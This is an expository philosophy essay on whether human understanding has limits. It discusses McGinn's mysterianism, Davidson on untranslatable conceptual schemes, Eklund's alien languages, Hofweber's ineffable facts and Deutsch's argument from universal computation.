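Scientists often discover things they cannot see, but McGinn argues that they could not discover P in the same way. He thinks people form concepts of unseen things by extending what they observe. They arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining something like an ordinary object but much smaller. Smaller versions of what we see in the brain would be no more help than the originals. A looser method would not help either, he argues, because scientists introduce new concepts only to explain their data. The physical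 events in a brain have physical explanations, so scientists never need to mention consciousness to explain them, and therefore never need P.

That last argument works only if all the data are physical. But researchers also ask people what they are experiencing and compare the answers with their brain activity. The researchers are then trying to explain a connection between brain and experience, which is what P is supposed to explain. McGinn could say that they will find only correlations, but he would need a further reason for that.

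McGinn's list of two routes may also be incomplete. He asks whether any possible mind could find P, or whether the problem is closed only to some minds, as arithmetic is to armadillos. He suggests that a mind might find P if it formed all its concepts independently of the senses and introspection, as people seem to form mathematical concepts. But if people already have some concepts of that kind, he has to explain why they could never form one for P. He is clear that more brainpower would not be enough, since our descendants could have far larger frontal lobes and be just as baffled if they formed their concepts of the brain as we do.

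McGinn illustrates such a limit with the Humean mind, whose ideas are all copies of perceptions. It could observe that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter. Without the concept of a molecule, it could not explain why, or tell whether this had to happen. The connection would seem arbitrary to it, although anyone who knows about molecules finds it ordinary. McGinn thinks the link between brain and experience seems strange to us for the same reason.

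The example shows that a mystery can come from the observer. It is weaker evidence that the mystery about the brain and experience does, because we can describe the Humean mind's defect from outside. McGinn also mentions a rival explanation, that people know about the brain through their senses and about experience through introspection, so the link between the two would seem mysterious even if they knew P. He doubts this because people easily connect what they see with what they touch.

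### Whether McGinn proves only that people would stay puzzled

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of using "understand" in two senses. He needs to show representational closure, meaning that people cannot represent the true theory of consciousness. In their view, his arguments show at most psychological closure, meaning that any such theory would seem baffling. Scientists might still be able to state the true theory and test it.

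The charge fits some of McGinn's steps better than others. When he asks readers to imagine a property that would remove the mystery, he is testing whether they would be satisfied, and a correct theory might not satisfy them. The bat argument has the same weakness, since people might be able to state a theory of the bat's experience without knowing what the experience is like. The charge fits his argument about how scientists form concepts less well. If scientists could never have a reason to introduce the concept of P, they could not state the theory at all. That would be representational closure, so the argument is of the right kind, though it leaves out people's reports of their experiences.

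McGinn (1993) later proposed a more general explanation of closure in *Problems in Philosophy*. He suggested that people understand something by breaking it down into basic parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, which he called "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Vlerick and Boudry explain that he thinks conscious states are not built out of parts of the brain in this way, and that the self and free will can't be explained this way either. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) still lists among his main claims that mechanism is the basic standard of what humans find intelligible.

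CALM is a reasonable description of what people find satisfying in an explanation, but it is less convincing as a limit on the theories they can state. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists can write down the exact joint state of two "entangled" particles, even though nobody can work it out from a separate state for each particle. McGinn himself seems to want a better account. His undated post *Cognitive Closure Generalized* calls closure a biological law but says that the suggested explanations of it are not very impressive. Without a better explanation, much of the evidence for a limit is that a problem has remained unsolved for a long time, which McGinn described in 1989 as suggestive but hardly conclusive.

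A problem can also remain unsolved because the problem itself is flawed. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of how an eternal soul enters and leaves a mortal body, which has no natural explanation because nothing of the kind happens. McGinn's change of mind about free will shows how hard it is to tell flawed problems from those beyond human understanding. In 1989, he thought the concept was incoherent and that no hidden property would rescue it. By 1993, he had added it to the problems that have a natural solution humans cannot reach.

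In another paper, Demircioğlu also objects that McGinn's reasons for closure contradict his claim that there is a natural solution. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, defends McGinn against the charge of contradiction. Even if there is none, McGinn has not shown that consciousness is beyond our understanding. Vlerick and Boudry add that the failure of his argument doesn't show that we can understand it.

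### Whether people can understand a question but not its answer

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel thinks McGinn's position is incoherent. In a 2003 paper, he argues that people cannot understand a problem unless they can understand its possible solutions. As Bevandić explains the reasoning, someone who understands the question "Does John love Mary?" must understand both "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary", even if they don't know which is true. Someone who asks how much John weighs must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and that "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that the possible answers to a question define it. If people could not conceive of any solution to the problem of consciousness, they would not fully understand the problem, and McGinn would not be entitled to draw conclusions about it.

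Kriegel thinks consciousness is hard to explain, but that people may just have failed to make the right discovery, and that nobody knows why. He also accepts that an evolved mind could not be immune to every kind of principled ignorance, so he rejects only some claims about the limits of human understanding.

Demircioğlu answered him in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (*Acta Analytica*, 2017, first published in 2016). According to Bevandić, he first argues that people often understand a question without understanding every possible answer. A child can ask where something is, although some correct answers would require the theory of relativity. Someone who can count only to ten and knows only kilograms can still ask how much John weighs. A colour-blind person understands the question of what it is like to see red but cannot form the answer.

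His second point is that McGinn can meet a looser version of Kriegel's demand. People know roughly what sort of thing P would be, because it would explain consciousness in the same ordinary way that biologists explain how the liver produces bile, but they cannot fill in the details. His third is that McGinn could agree with Kriegel that people do not fully understand the problem. McGinn says the problem is strangely hard to state, and he blames this on the same poor concepts of brain and mind that keep us from the solution.

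The reply succeeds against Kriegel's general principle, but the principle still holds for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who understands such a question understands both answers. It does not hold for questions that ask why or how, because someone who understands "what explains this?" may know only what the answer has to do. The problem of consciousness is a question of this kind, so McGinn's position is coherent, which is all that Demircioğlu needed to show. Bevandić agrees with him about Kriegel but thinks that both sides overlook the simpler possibility that people lack the concepts for a solution today and will acquire them later while working on something else.

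There may also be closure that Kriegel's argument does not address. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, suggests that there could be questions people cannot ask because they lack the concepts. Hofweber illustrates what this might be like with a creature that can talk only about whole numbers and about adding, subtracting and multiplying them. The result is always another whole number, so the creature can state the answer to every question it can ask. It would never come across a half, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two of the numbers it knows.

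This creature fully meets Kriegel's condition, yet it is closed to almost all of the numbers around it and would not be puzzled by them. If people are in a similar position, philosophers could not find the limit of human understanding by looking for problems that baffle everyone, as McGinn does. They would have to ask whether there could be facts that no human language can express.

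## Whether reality could have a structure that no human language expresses

Some linguists and philosophers have suggested that speakers of very different languages think with different "conceptual schemes". The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics so unlike ours that nobody could match it to English. If schemes can differ that much, another kind of creature might have one that people could never share, and might use it to grasp truths that no human language expresses. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make good sense of this idea.

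Davidson first points out that people who believe in such differences have no trouble describing them. Whorf explains Hopi sentences in English. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists from different traditions live in different worlds, yet he describes the older worlds in modern terms. People often liken schemes to points of view, but comparing two points of view requires a map that shows both. If such a map exists, the schemes are not so different.

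### Why Davidson rejects untranslatable languages

Davidson's argument starts by identifying schemes with languages. An English speaker and a Hopi speaker share a scheme if someone could translate between their languages. A scheme wholly different from ours would therefore be a language that nobody could translate into ours at all.

One quick argument against the possibility of a language we could never translate is that any evidence that we could never interpret a creature's noises would also be evidence that the noises were not speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true, but he wants to argue for it rather than simply define a language as something we can translate.

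He notes that speaking requires many beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intentionally present himself as believing it. It is hard to see how an observer could attribute such a specific belief to a creature without translating its words. We also cannot identify an untranslatable language through a chain of translators. Suppose we could translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, which we could not follow. We would know this only from our own translation of his words, and we would have to wonder whether we had translated him correctly.

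Believers in alien schemes therefore need a way to identify something as a language without translating it. Davidson considers two. The first is that a language organises the world or our experience of it. Davidson replies that organising something means arranging the things in it, as a person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts. A language that organised nature would have to pick out things in nature, and so would have to be much like our own. The second is that a language fits experience, as a good theory fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just true. An alien scheme would then be a body of sentences that are mostly true but that nobody can translate.

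Davidson's last argument against this possibility concerns the word "true". The logician Alfred Tarski held that a good theory of truth for a language must produce, for each sentence of that language, a statement like: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into the language of whoever gives the theory. Davidson thinks Tarski's condition captures our best understanding of truth, and concludes that we do not understand truth independently of translation. If he is right, we also don't understand what it would mean for a sentence to be true but untranslatable.

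Davidson has no objection to small failures of translation, because the rest of the language makes them intelligible. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted boat. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. We decide between these by assuming that he is right about most things. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks interpreters cannot begin without it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that an interpreter works out what a speaker means by finding what causes the speaker to accept a sentence in their shared surroundings. Anyone we succeed in interpreting will therefore largely agree with us. Where disagreements remain, we never have to attribute them to different concepts instead of different beliefs.

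Davidson concludes that we could never be "in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts. He also refuses to conclude that everybody shares one conceptual scheme, arguing that if people cannot make sense of schemes being different, they cannot make sense of their being the same.

### What people could recognise and what could exist

A realist can accept that we could never recognise a wholly untranslatable language, or tell that its users were speaking, and still hold that such a language might exist. Nagel, whose example of people with a permanent mental age of nine appeared in the previous section, replies to Davidson along these lines.

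Davidson's remark about truth is supposed to block this reply. If "true" means nothing to us apart from translation, the realist has not described truths that we cannot translate. This step looks too strong. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but scholars can easily suppose that some of the tablets record true things. Davidson could answer that scholars could translate the tablets with more evidence. But people can still apply the word "true" before they have a translation, and he would need a further reason why they could not apply it where translation is impossible.

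McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, takes a position between the two. He argues that people cannot form the concept of an alien scheme, but he allows that alien schemes may exist. This fits his general view of closure, but it awkwardly commits him to saying that there may be something he has no concept of.

Davidson's argument also has a gap that matters more for the question of higher minds. He mentions in passing that he will neglect cases in which translation works in only one direction. A creature whose understanding exceeded ours as an adult's exceeds a small child's would be such a case, because presumably it could translate everything we say but we could not translate everything it says. Hernández Iglesias, who does not want to defend relativism, objects in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that ruling out untranslatable languages is incompatible with explanations of how people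 learn languages and how languages evolve. A two-year-old, for instance, cannot put most of her parents' conversation into her own words, yet both she and her parents are speaking a language.

Nagel accuses Davidson of idealism for letting our capacity for thought limit what exists. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel explains only why it is natural to reject this view and never states the reasons philosophers have given for it. Edward also thinks the charge is mistaken. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The players tell her the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her how on the board, but she cannot follow, and tests suggest she never will. The explanation uses no concept she lacks. In the same way, higher beings might state truths in our own vocabulary that we could not understand. The child's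 difficulty may come only from a poor memory, which would make it a less interesting kind of limit. But Edward is right that Davidson's claim concerns what people can state. Even if that claim is correct, it rules out only representational closure, and psychological closure remains possible.

### What makes a language alien

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, thinks there could be languages far stranger than Hopi. Most people assume that the world consists of objects that have properties and stand in relations to one another. Eklund's *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy* calls this so orthodox that people may need reminding it is a view at all. It also matches the sentences people use. In "Socrates is wise", "Socrates" names an object and "is wise" attributes a property to it. Philosophers may therefore have mistaken the structure of their sentences for the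 structure of the world.

His 2024 book *Alien Structure* opens with an explorer who visits a distant planet. The inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nobody can restate it with names and predicates. The explorer learns the language by living among them and teaches ours to some of them. They learn when to say our sentences, but they find it incredible that the world could contain what would make those sentences true, such as objects with properties.

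Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, gives a more exact definition. One language is alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of meaning, or additional ways of combining meanings, and not just additional words. For example, predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic. Propositional logic treats whole sentences as units and joins them with words like "and" and "not". Predicate logic also breaks sentences into names and predicates and has signs for "every" and "some", so it can show why "Every squirrel is asleep" and "Rufus is a squirrel" together imply that Rufus is asleep. Propositional logic can't show this because it represents the three sentences as unrelated letters. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language, including the usual languages of logic. It is *thoroughly* alien if, like the language of the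 explorer's planet, it also builds its sentences from alien kinds of expression instead of familiar ones.

Unusual grammar alone does not let a language express something that human languages cannot. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund mentions a language without nouns from a short story by Jorge Luis Borges. Its speakers express "the moon rose above the river" as something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund considers this strange but still familiar in kind, because it relies on verbs. Another candidate is a "flat" language with only one type of expression, in which a sentence might be "abg". But if "abg" means only that three things stand in a certain relation, English can express it too.

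Critics can raise what Eklund calls the disguise objection against any example of an alien language. If he explains an alien sentence in English, they can reply that it was English in disguise, and if he refuses to explain it, they can ask whether it means anything. He answers that the objection makes it hard to argue for alien languages by example, but is not a strong argument that there are none. People who believe in ineffable facts are in much the same position.

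A story by the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy, whom Eklund quotes, suggests what a deeper difference might be like. An earthling explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things, and that a noun phrase and a verb phrase together make a sentence, which is true or false. The Martian assumes that a sentence combines with another kind of phrase to make a larger unit, which relates to the world in a third way, and so on. The earthling protests that people stop at sentences, because combining sentences only produces longer ones, which are again true or false. It is not obvious why every language would have to stop there.

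Mahant (2025), in a review also titled *Alien Structure*, describes how Eklund constructs milder examples. Eklund takes a false theory of how our words work and imagines a language for which it is true. For example, suppose that in English a name and a predicate can pick out the same thing, as "wisdom" and "is wise" perhaps do. A philosopher who denied this would be wrong about English but might be right about another possible language, whose names would stand for a slightly different category of thing.

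According to Mahant, Eklund's argument that alien languages are possible comes down to "Why not?" It would be a miracle if the languages people happen to know included every possible kind. This is reasonable, and it resembles Hofweber's point that a perfect match between the facts and our abilities would be a coincidence. But a language can be possible even if its distinctive features don't correspond to anything in reality. In Eklund's own example, the word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and no difference between bridges corresponds to this. Eklund leaves three views open, and our languages would miss something only on some of them. Familiar and alien languages may compete to describe reality correctly, reality may contain both kinds of structure, or it may have no such structure, in which case either kind of language will do.

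Davidson would ask how the explorer knew she had learned the language. Mahant raises a related worry that people can examine words and grammar but not the meanings behind them. If very different grammars can express the same meaning, the same grammar could presumably express very different meanings, so aliens could utter perfect English sentences and mean something alien by them. Mahant notes that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have suggested something like this about the output of AI systems.

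Davidson's argument has less force against a language that is only partly alien. If we could translate most of what a creature said, we would have good reason to think the rest was speech too. We could then suspect that the untranslated part contained a kind of meaning we did not have.

### Describing a structure and displaying it

Eklund distinguishes between describing a structure and "presenting", or displaying, it. This is how he explains writing a book in English about structures that English supposedly cannot express. People can describe alien structure by saying, for example, that alien terms stand for something other than objects. But a structure counts as alien only if no familiar language could display it.

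According to Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, a sentence that displays reality must be true, and its form must correspond to the part of reality that makes it true. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are plausibly true because of the same facts. But the second makes it look as if those facts involved an object called zero, so a philosopher who does not believe in numbers would say that the first displays them better. Similarly, if people agreed to let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise, "A" would express a truth, but it would not seem to show an object with a property, as "Socrates is wise" does.

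Richardson, of Duke University, rejects the distinction as Eklund draws it. He starts from a method much like the one by which Hofweber's visitor gives us a name. In his example, angels have a word, "flurg", in their alien language, and we introduce the word "F", stipulating that it refers to whatever they refer to with "flurg". Eklund had considered this move and replied that we might refer to the same thing but would not represent it as the angels do, or, in his terms, that "F" would not display it.

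Richardson answers that any sign can display a structure if people assign the right roles to its parts. The letter "A" consists of an upside-down V and a crossbar. Let the upside-down V stand for being wise and the crossbar for Socrates, and let the fact that they are joined stand for Socrates' being wise. The letter now displays an object with a property just as well as the sentence does. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism. Someone who joins the parts and then applies the map gets the same result as someone who applies the map to each part and then joins the results. If the map is called *h*, then:

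*h*(crossbar joined to upside-down V) = *h*(crossbar) followed by *h*(upside-down V) = "Socrates" followed by "is wise"

Richardson then imagines an alien sign, ⊙, made of a dot and a circle. We could invent the word "CO" to stand for the same thing. Its letters even match the parts of the sign, since one could stretch the dot into a C and the circle into an O without tearing or gluing. Richardson uses the shapes only to illustrate that marks on paper do not display reality by themselves, so nothing in our alphabet prevents our words from displaying alien structure.

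This is convincing about marks, but Richardson could match the parts of the letter "A" to Socrates and wisdom because he already understood both, and nobody has that knowledge of the alien case. He accepts this when he turns from the shapes of signs to their logical form, the structure of what they mean. "Socrates is wise" has two parts in its logical form, and "Socrates instantiates wisdom" has three. If the fact has two parts, the first sentence displays it better. Richardson replies that people could decide to use the second sentence with the logical form of the first. But he concedes that he cannot construct a map for an alien logical form, because he would first have to describe that form in his own terms. Instead he stipulates that "F" is to have a logical form that preserves whatever makes the alien term a good display. He admits that this might be impossible in practice, but sees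 no reason why it should be impossible in principle.

It is doubtful whether Richardson's stipulation gives us the alien structure. If someone who knows only propositional logic declares that his letter P has the logical form of "Every squirrel is asleep", he still cannot infer from P that Rufus the squirrel is asleep. He would first have to learn the rules for names, predicates and "every", which would add predicate logic to his language. Similarly, Richardson's stipulation seems either to leave the alien structure unusable or to require us to learn part of the alien language. Eklund claimed that familiar languages could not display what an alien one can, but he never denied that people might learn an alien language.

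Richardson would probably say that the man with the letter P lacks only understanding, which he thinks is the real difference between us and the angels. On his account, people understand a sentence indirectly if they know that it has a certain meaning, and directly if they hear it and thereby think the thought it expresses. We could understand "flurg" indirectly, by knowing that it refers to whatever the angels use it to refer to, but we might be unable to think what an angel thinks on hearing it.

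Richardson therefore defines an alien language as one that nobody could directly understand in full without mental resources that familiar languages do not require. He imagines a language that its speakers can understand only by forming mental images. If people do not need images to understand English, this language is alien by his definition. But people can form images, so they may be able to understand some alien languages. Others might require resources that people lack.

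Richardson does not claim to have ruled out facts that human beings cannot represent, which Hofweber calls ineffable. In Richardson's view, a community can give a word its meaning by agreement, but it is not clear that anyone can gain a new thought that way. If no one can, people could have a word for an alien fact and still be unable to think about that fact. Hofweber would count such a fact as ineffable, since under his test we cannot borrow names for whole facts.

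### Why a limit might never show

If there are facts that people cannot represent, it is puzzling that nobody ever seems to run into one. People do not open a door and see something that none of their concepts apply to. Hofweber contrasts this with a creature that has concepts only for things whose English names begin with the letter b. It could think about bees and bread, but it would keep seeing things it had no concept for and would soon notice that it was limited.

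Hofweber thinks that a different kind of limit could stay hidden, like that of the beings in the previous section who can talk only about integers (zero and the positive and negative whole numbers) and about adding, subtracting and multiplying them. The integers are "closed" under these three operations, which means that the result is always another integer, so these beings can answer even 8 − 10, which is −2. Beings who had subtraction but no negative numbers could realise that something was missing, because they could ask what 4 − 7 is and find that they had no answer.

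The beings who have all the integers never get such a hint, because no question they can ask has a fraction as its answer. Hofweber points out in a post for the Blog of the APA, *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, that a single extra number would take them further. If somebody gave them ½, they could add 1 to get 1½, or multiply ½ by itself to get ¼. They would still never reach ⅓, because every fraction they could make would have a power of two as its denominator. With the concept of division, they could reach every fraction.

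The example depends on the beings' language being very simple, so Hofweber specifies that it has no variables and no words for "some" or "every". If it had them, the beings could ask whether some number added to itself gives 1. They might answer "no", but the question would at least point towards what they were missing.

An algebra, in the sense Hofweber needs, is a collection of things together with operations that never lead outside it. Adding or multiplying integers always gives another integer, so the integers form a smaller algebra inside the algebra of fractions. Hofweber's "sub-algebra hypothesis" is that the facts people can represent form a similar closed system inside a larger reality, with relations such as causing and explaining in place of addition and multiplication. On this hypothesis, if people can represent an event, they can also represent its cause, and if they can represent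 a fact, they can also represent its explanation. They could keep asking why things happen and never need a concept they could not form. Yet the facts they cannot represent might still be all around them, just as there are fractions between the integers.

Hofweber allows for exceptions. For instance, people can ask what all the ineffable facts are but cannot state the answer. He still thinks that ineffable facts would make no difference to ordinary inquiry, such as finding out what killed the dinosaurs, but that they would matter to questions about reality as a whole. If the integer beings could ask whether everything is an integer, they would think the answer was obviously yes. People who find it obvious that everything is material might be making the same mistake. Hofweber concludes that metaphysicians should be humble about such questions, even when they can state both possible answers.

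He denies that this is an idle doubt, like the thought that there might be invisible people in the room. Nobody has a reason to believe in invisible people, but he thinks there are good reasons to believe in ineffable facts. Those reasons have to come from something other than the sub-algebra hypothesis, which only removes an objection to the arguments from analogy and coincidence. The hypothesis implies that people will never encounter an ineffable fact, but they would not encounter one if there were none either, so their experience cannot favour either view.

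Hofweber's hypothesis also conflicts with McGinn's view. McGinn thinks people can represent the fact that experience depends on the brain but cannot represent its explanation. If he is right, being able to think about a fact does not guarantee being able to think about its explanation, and people reached this limit long ago. If Hofweber's hypothesis holds for all explanations, people are able to state the explanation of consciousness, even if they never find it. Someone who believes in human limits has to choose between these views, at least in this case.

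### Whether there could be a fact that people cannot state

Hofweber developed the sub-algebra hypothesis to explain how ineffable facts could be hidden from us, but he thinks there are probably no such facts. The arguments for them assume that facts exist independently of us, like stars, and that people can represent some of them. He rejects this assumption because of his view of what people do when they talk about facts.

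Hofweber (2021), in *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, gives a short version of the argument, which begins with phrases such as "that snow is white". Many philosophers think this phrase refers to a thing, a fact or proposition, as the name "Socrates" refers to a man. Hofweber calls their view externalism. His own view, internalism, is that the phrase does not refer to anything. If Ann says that snow is white, the words "that snow is white" specify what she says without naming an object. He points out that fearing that your mother will find out is a fear about your mother, while fearing the fact that she will find out would be a fear of a fact.

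An externalist can reply that if Ann says that snow is white, it follows that she says something, so there must be a thing that she says. Hofweber answers that words like "something" are sometimes about the things that exist, and sometimes only let people draw certain inferences. For example, if his daughter wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. Here, "she wants something" is equivalent to an endless list joined by "or": she wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, and so on through every term that our language can put in that place. "Everything" works similarly, but with "and".

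If people talk about facts in this second way, then "every fact is one that people can represent" is equivalent to another endless list, with items such as "if it is a fact that snow is white, people can represent that snow is white" and "if it is a fact that electrons have mass, people can represent that electrons have mass." Each item uses a sentence of our own language to describe the fact, so people can represent that fact and the item is true. The whole list is therefore true, and there are no ineffable facts.

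An obvious objection is that there are more facts than sentences. Every sentence has a finite length and uses a finite stock of words, so all possible sentences would fit in an infinite numbered list. Mathematicians have proved that no such list could contain all the real numbers, which include every infinite decimal. Yet for each real number, it is a separate fact that it is a real number. Hofweber deals with this by adding placeholders to the sentences on his list. In "x is a real number", the x can stand for any object, including those people have no name for, so one sentence covers all of these facts. This is also why he wants a notion of the ineffable that takes for granted that people have access to every object.

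Hofweber realises that this may look like a trick, like proving that you own everything by insisting that "everything" covers only your own possessions. He replies that he is describing what the word normally means when people talk about facts, not restricting it, and that they have no broader use of it.

The integer beings show why this reply is hard to accept. Suppose their language gained a word for facts that worked as Hofweber thinks ours does. They could then follow his argument and correctly conclude, in their own language, that they can represent every fact. We would know that they had never represented the fact that ½ is less than 1, and a higher creature might think the same about us. Hofweber answers that such a creature could be superior to us in many ways, but it would not have more facts than we do. People could call the extra things it had facts*, with an asterisk, and say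 that they have truth* instead of truth. He argues that inquiry aims at truth, and that nobody starting from where we are could rationally give up that aim in favour of truth*.

Hofweber (2022), in *Inescapable concepts*, accepts that an answer we get by studying our words may be correct but shallow if we could have asked a better question. He gives the example of numbers. In "Jupiter has four moons", the word "four" behaves like an adjective. If number words never refer to anything, then the number four does not exist. But there might still be things very like numbers, and perhaps philosophers should have been asking about those. Hofweber therefore has to show that people cannot replace the concept of a fact with a better one.

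Even if Hofweber's argument succeeds, the worry behind the argument from analogy remains. People need not abandon truth to wonder whether another mind has something else that is just as useful to it. Eklund regards this as a real possibility, and Mahant reports that one chapter of Eklund's book is about languages whose sentences* aim at truth*. People might still be missing something, though Hofweber's argument implies that they would be wrong to call it "facts".

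The argument also commits Hofweber to a form of idealism, the view that Nagel thought discredited his opponents. Hofweber accepts the label but limits what it covers. Electrons existed before people did, and what is true about them does not generally depend on us. But the range of what anyone could truly say about electrons or anything else does depend on us, because talk about facts cannot extend beyond what our own language can express. He calls this conceptual idealism. It explains the seemingly unlikely match between the facts and our ability to represent them, but it requires denying that the totality of facts is independent of human language.

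He regards internalism as a largely empirical claim about what ordinary words mean, and philosophers and linguists still dispute it. He thinks that if internalism turned out to be false, people should accept ineffable facts and the sub-algebra hypothesis after all.

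## The case that human understanding has no fixed ceiling

Hofweber's optimism depends on how people use the word "fact". The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. He thinks people can understand anything an extraterrestrial or artificial intelligence can, because everything that can think at all has the same range of possible thoughts.

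### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple kind of computer made up of a long strip of paper divided into squares and a finite list of rules, such as "if this square contains a 1, erase it and move one square to the right". Turing showed that one such machine could imitate all the others if someone wrote their rules on its strip. This ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, is called computational universality. A person with a pencil, an eraser and enough paper has it too, since anyone who can read the rules can follow them.

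In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch uses this to answer the worry that machines might one day think so well that people would be like insects to them. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. All thinking, including the search for explanations, is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. A human being is a universal computer.
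4. People can therefore think anything that another mind can, unless they run out of time or memory.
5. Technology can make up any difference in speed or memory.
6. No other mind can therefore have thoughts that are out of human reach.

If the argument is sound, minds would still differ in what they happened to know, but all human limits would be what Hofweber calls de facto limits, like those that stop anyone from reciting every phone number.

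Step 2 is a mathematical result about Turing machines, and step 3 is hard to deny if the person has unlimited paper. Step 1 is more controversial. Deutsch defends it in Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Extraterrestrials, for example, might have a special piece of brain for concepts that we lack. Deutsch replies that any such piece would have to be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that calculated the same signals could do the same job, and people could add one to their own brains.

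This argument assumes that ordinary computers can calculate whatever a brain does. Some writers have speculated about "hypercomputers", physical systems that would compute things no Turing machine can. If an alien brain worked like that, a person with a pencil could not imitate it, but nobody has shown that any brain works that way.

*Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a Scientific American review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), sides with Rees. It argues that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that most physicists use quantum mechanics because it works, even though it makes no sense to them. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense under the "many worlds" interpretation, in which a particle follows every path open to it, each in a different universe. The reviewer replies that very few other physicists find this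 interpretation compelling. But physicists' bafflement would show at most psychological closure, since they can already state and test the theory.

### Running a program and understanding it

Step 4 assumes that someone who carries out a computation has the thought that the computation produces. The philosopher John Searle challenged this in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. His replies are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither their messages nor his replies.

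A common answer to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. This would defend the claim that thinking is computation, but it wouldn't help Deutsch, because if a woman worked through an alien's thoughts with pencil and paper, the whole system might understand something that she did not. People can have good reason to trust every step of a piece of reasoning without understanding the idea behind it. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with the AI system Claude and released in November 2026. Computers have checked it, but people do not yet understand it.

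Deutsch means that a human brain, with additions if necessary, could run the other mind's program itself, and the person would then presumably have the thought. But he tells Patel that the same is true of apes. He guesses that a human mind could be transferred into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, an ape's brain can run a physicist's program, yet no ape understands quantum theory.

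So universality cannot distinguish people from apes. McGinn defines closure in terms of a mind's ways of forming concepts, which in Deutsch's terms are mostly software. A person who replaced that software with an alien's would have a different type of mind, much as the altered ape would. To show that people as they are have no ceiling, Deutsch needs to show that they can reach every explanation with the software they already have.

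Deutsch does have an argument about software, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch thinks every thinking being must do this in fundamentally the same way, because no method can derive new explanations from data. This may be right about how people learn, but it doesn't follow that every true explanation is one that somebody could guess. Criticism cannot supply a good guess that never occurs to anyone, and Chomsky claimed that only some kinds of theory can occur to us.

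Deutsch also writes that, without running a true artificial thinker, nobody could prove which ideas it will never have. Even if he is right, there can be a limit that nobody can prove. Some open-ended programs also have obvious limits. For example, a program that prints the even numbers in order always produces something new but never prints an odd number.

Patel raises a more practical objection, citing a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults could not reliably do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether such people could invent a quantum algorithm. Deutsch replies that brain damage limits some people, but that hardware cannot explain the difficulties of a quarter of the population. He compares these adults to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn it. His own relatives, he says, quickly learned languages they had never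 meant to speak when they had to migrate to a very foreign place.

The comparison is fair for languages, which nearly all children learn. For quantum theory it is only a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because Deutsch can attribute any failure to motivation or culture. He regards his view that all interesting problems are soluble as a philosophical theory, and says that no experiment could refute it.

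### Time, memory and extra hardware

Real people have limited paper and time. Someone who carried out one step every second would need about 32 million years to finish a computation of 10¹⁵ steps. Some existing machines perform 10¹⁵ steps a second and would finish it in one second.

Deutsch replies in step 5 that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He notes that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. Patel doubts that anyone can increase a brain's speed and memory so easily.

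The reply covers both using computers and enhancing people's own minds. People already give long calculations to computers and read off the results, but they don't go through the steps themselves. Nobody can yet increase a person's own memory and speed a billionfold, but if engineers could, that person might go through the steps and grasp them. Unaltered people would still be no better at following the reasoning than before, and the dispute is about their limits.

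Still, Deutsch's argument makes it less likely that another mind would be superior because of some mysterious power that no tool could ever supply. If people are limited by speed or memory, they can also extend those limits gradually.

### Combining tools without end

Boudry and colleagues make a more cautious case. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, whose limits are rigid, while people may be more like universal computers. But they rely mainly on the history of mind extensions, which they argue are "combinatorial and open-ended", so nobody can say in advance how far these extensions will take us. Ten tools, for example, allow 1,013 different combinations of two or more, and an eleventh raises the number to 2,036.

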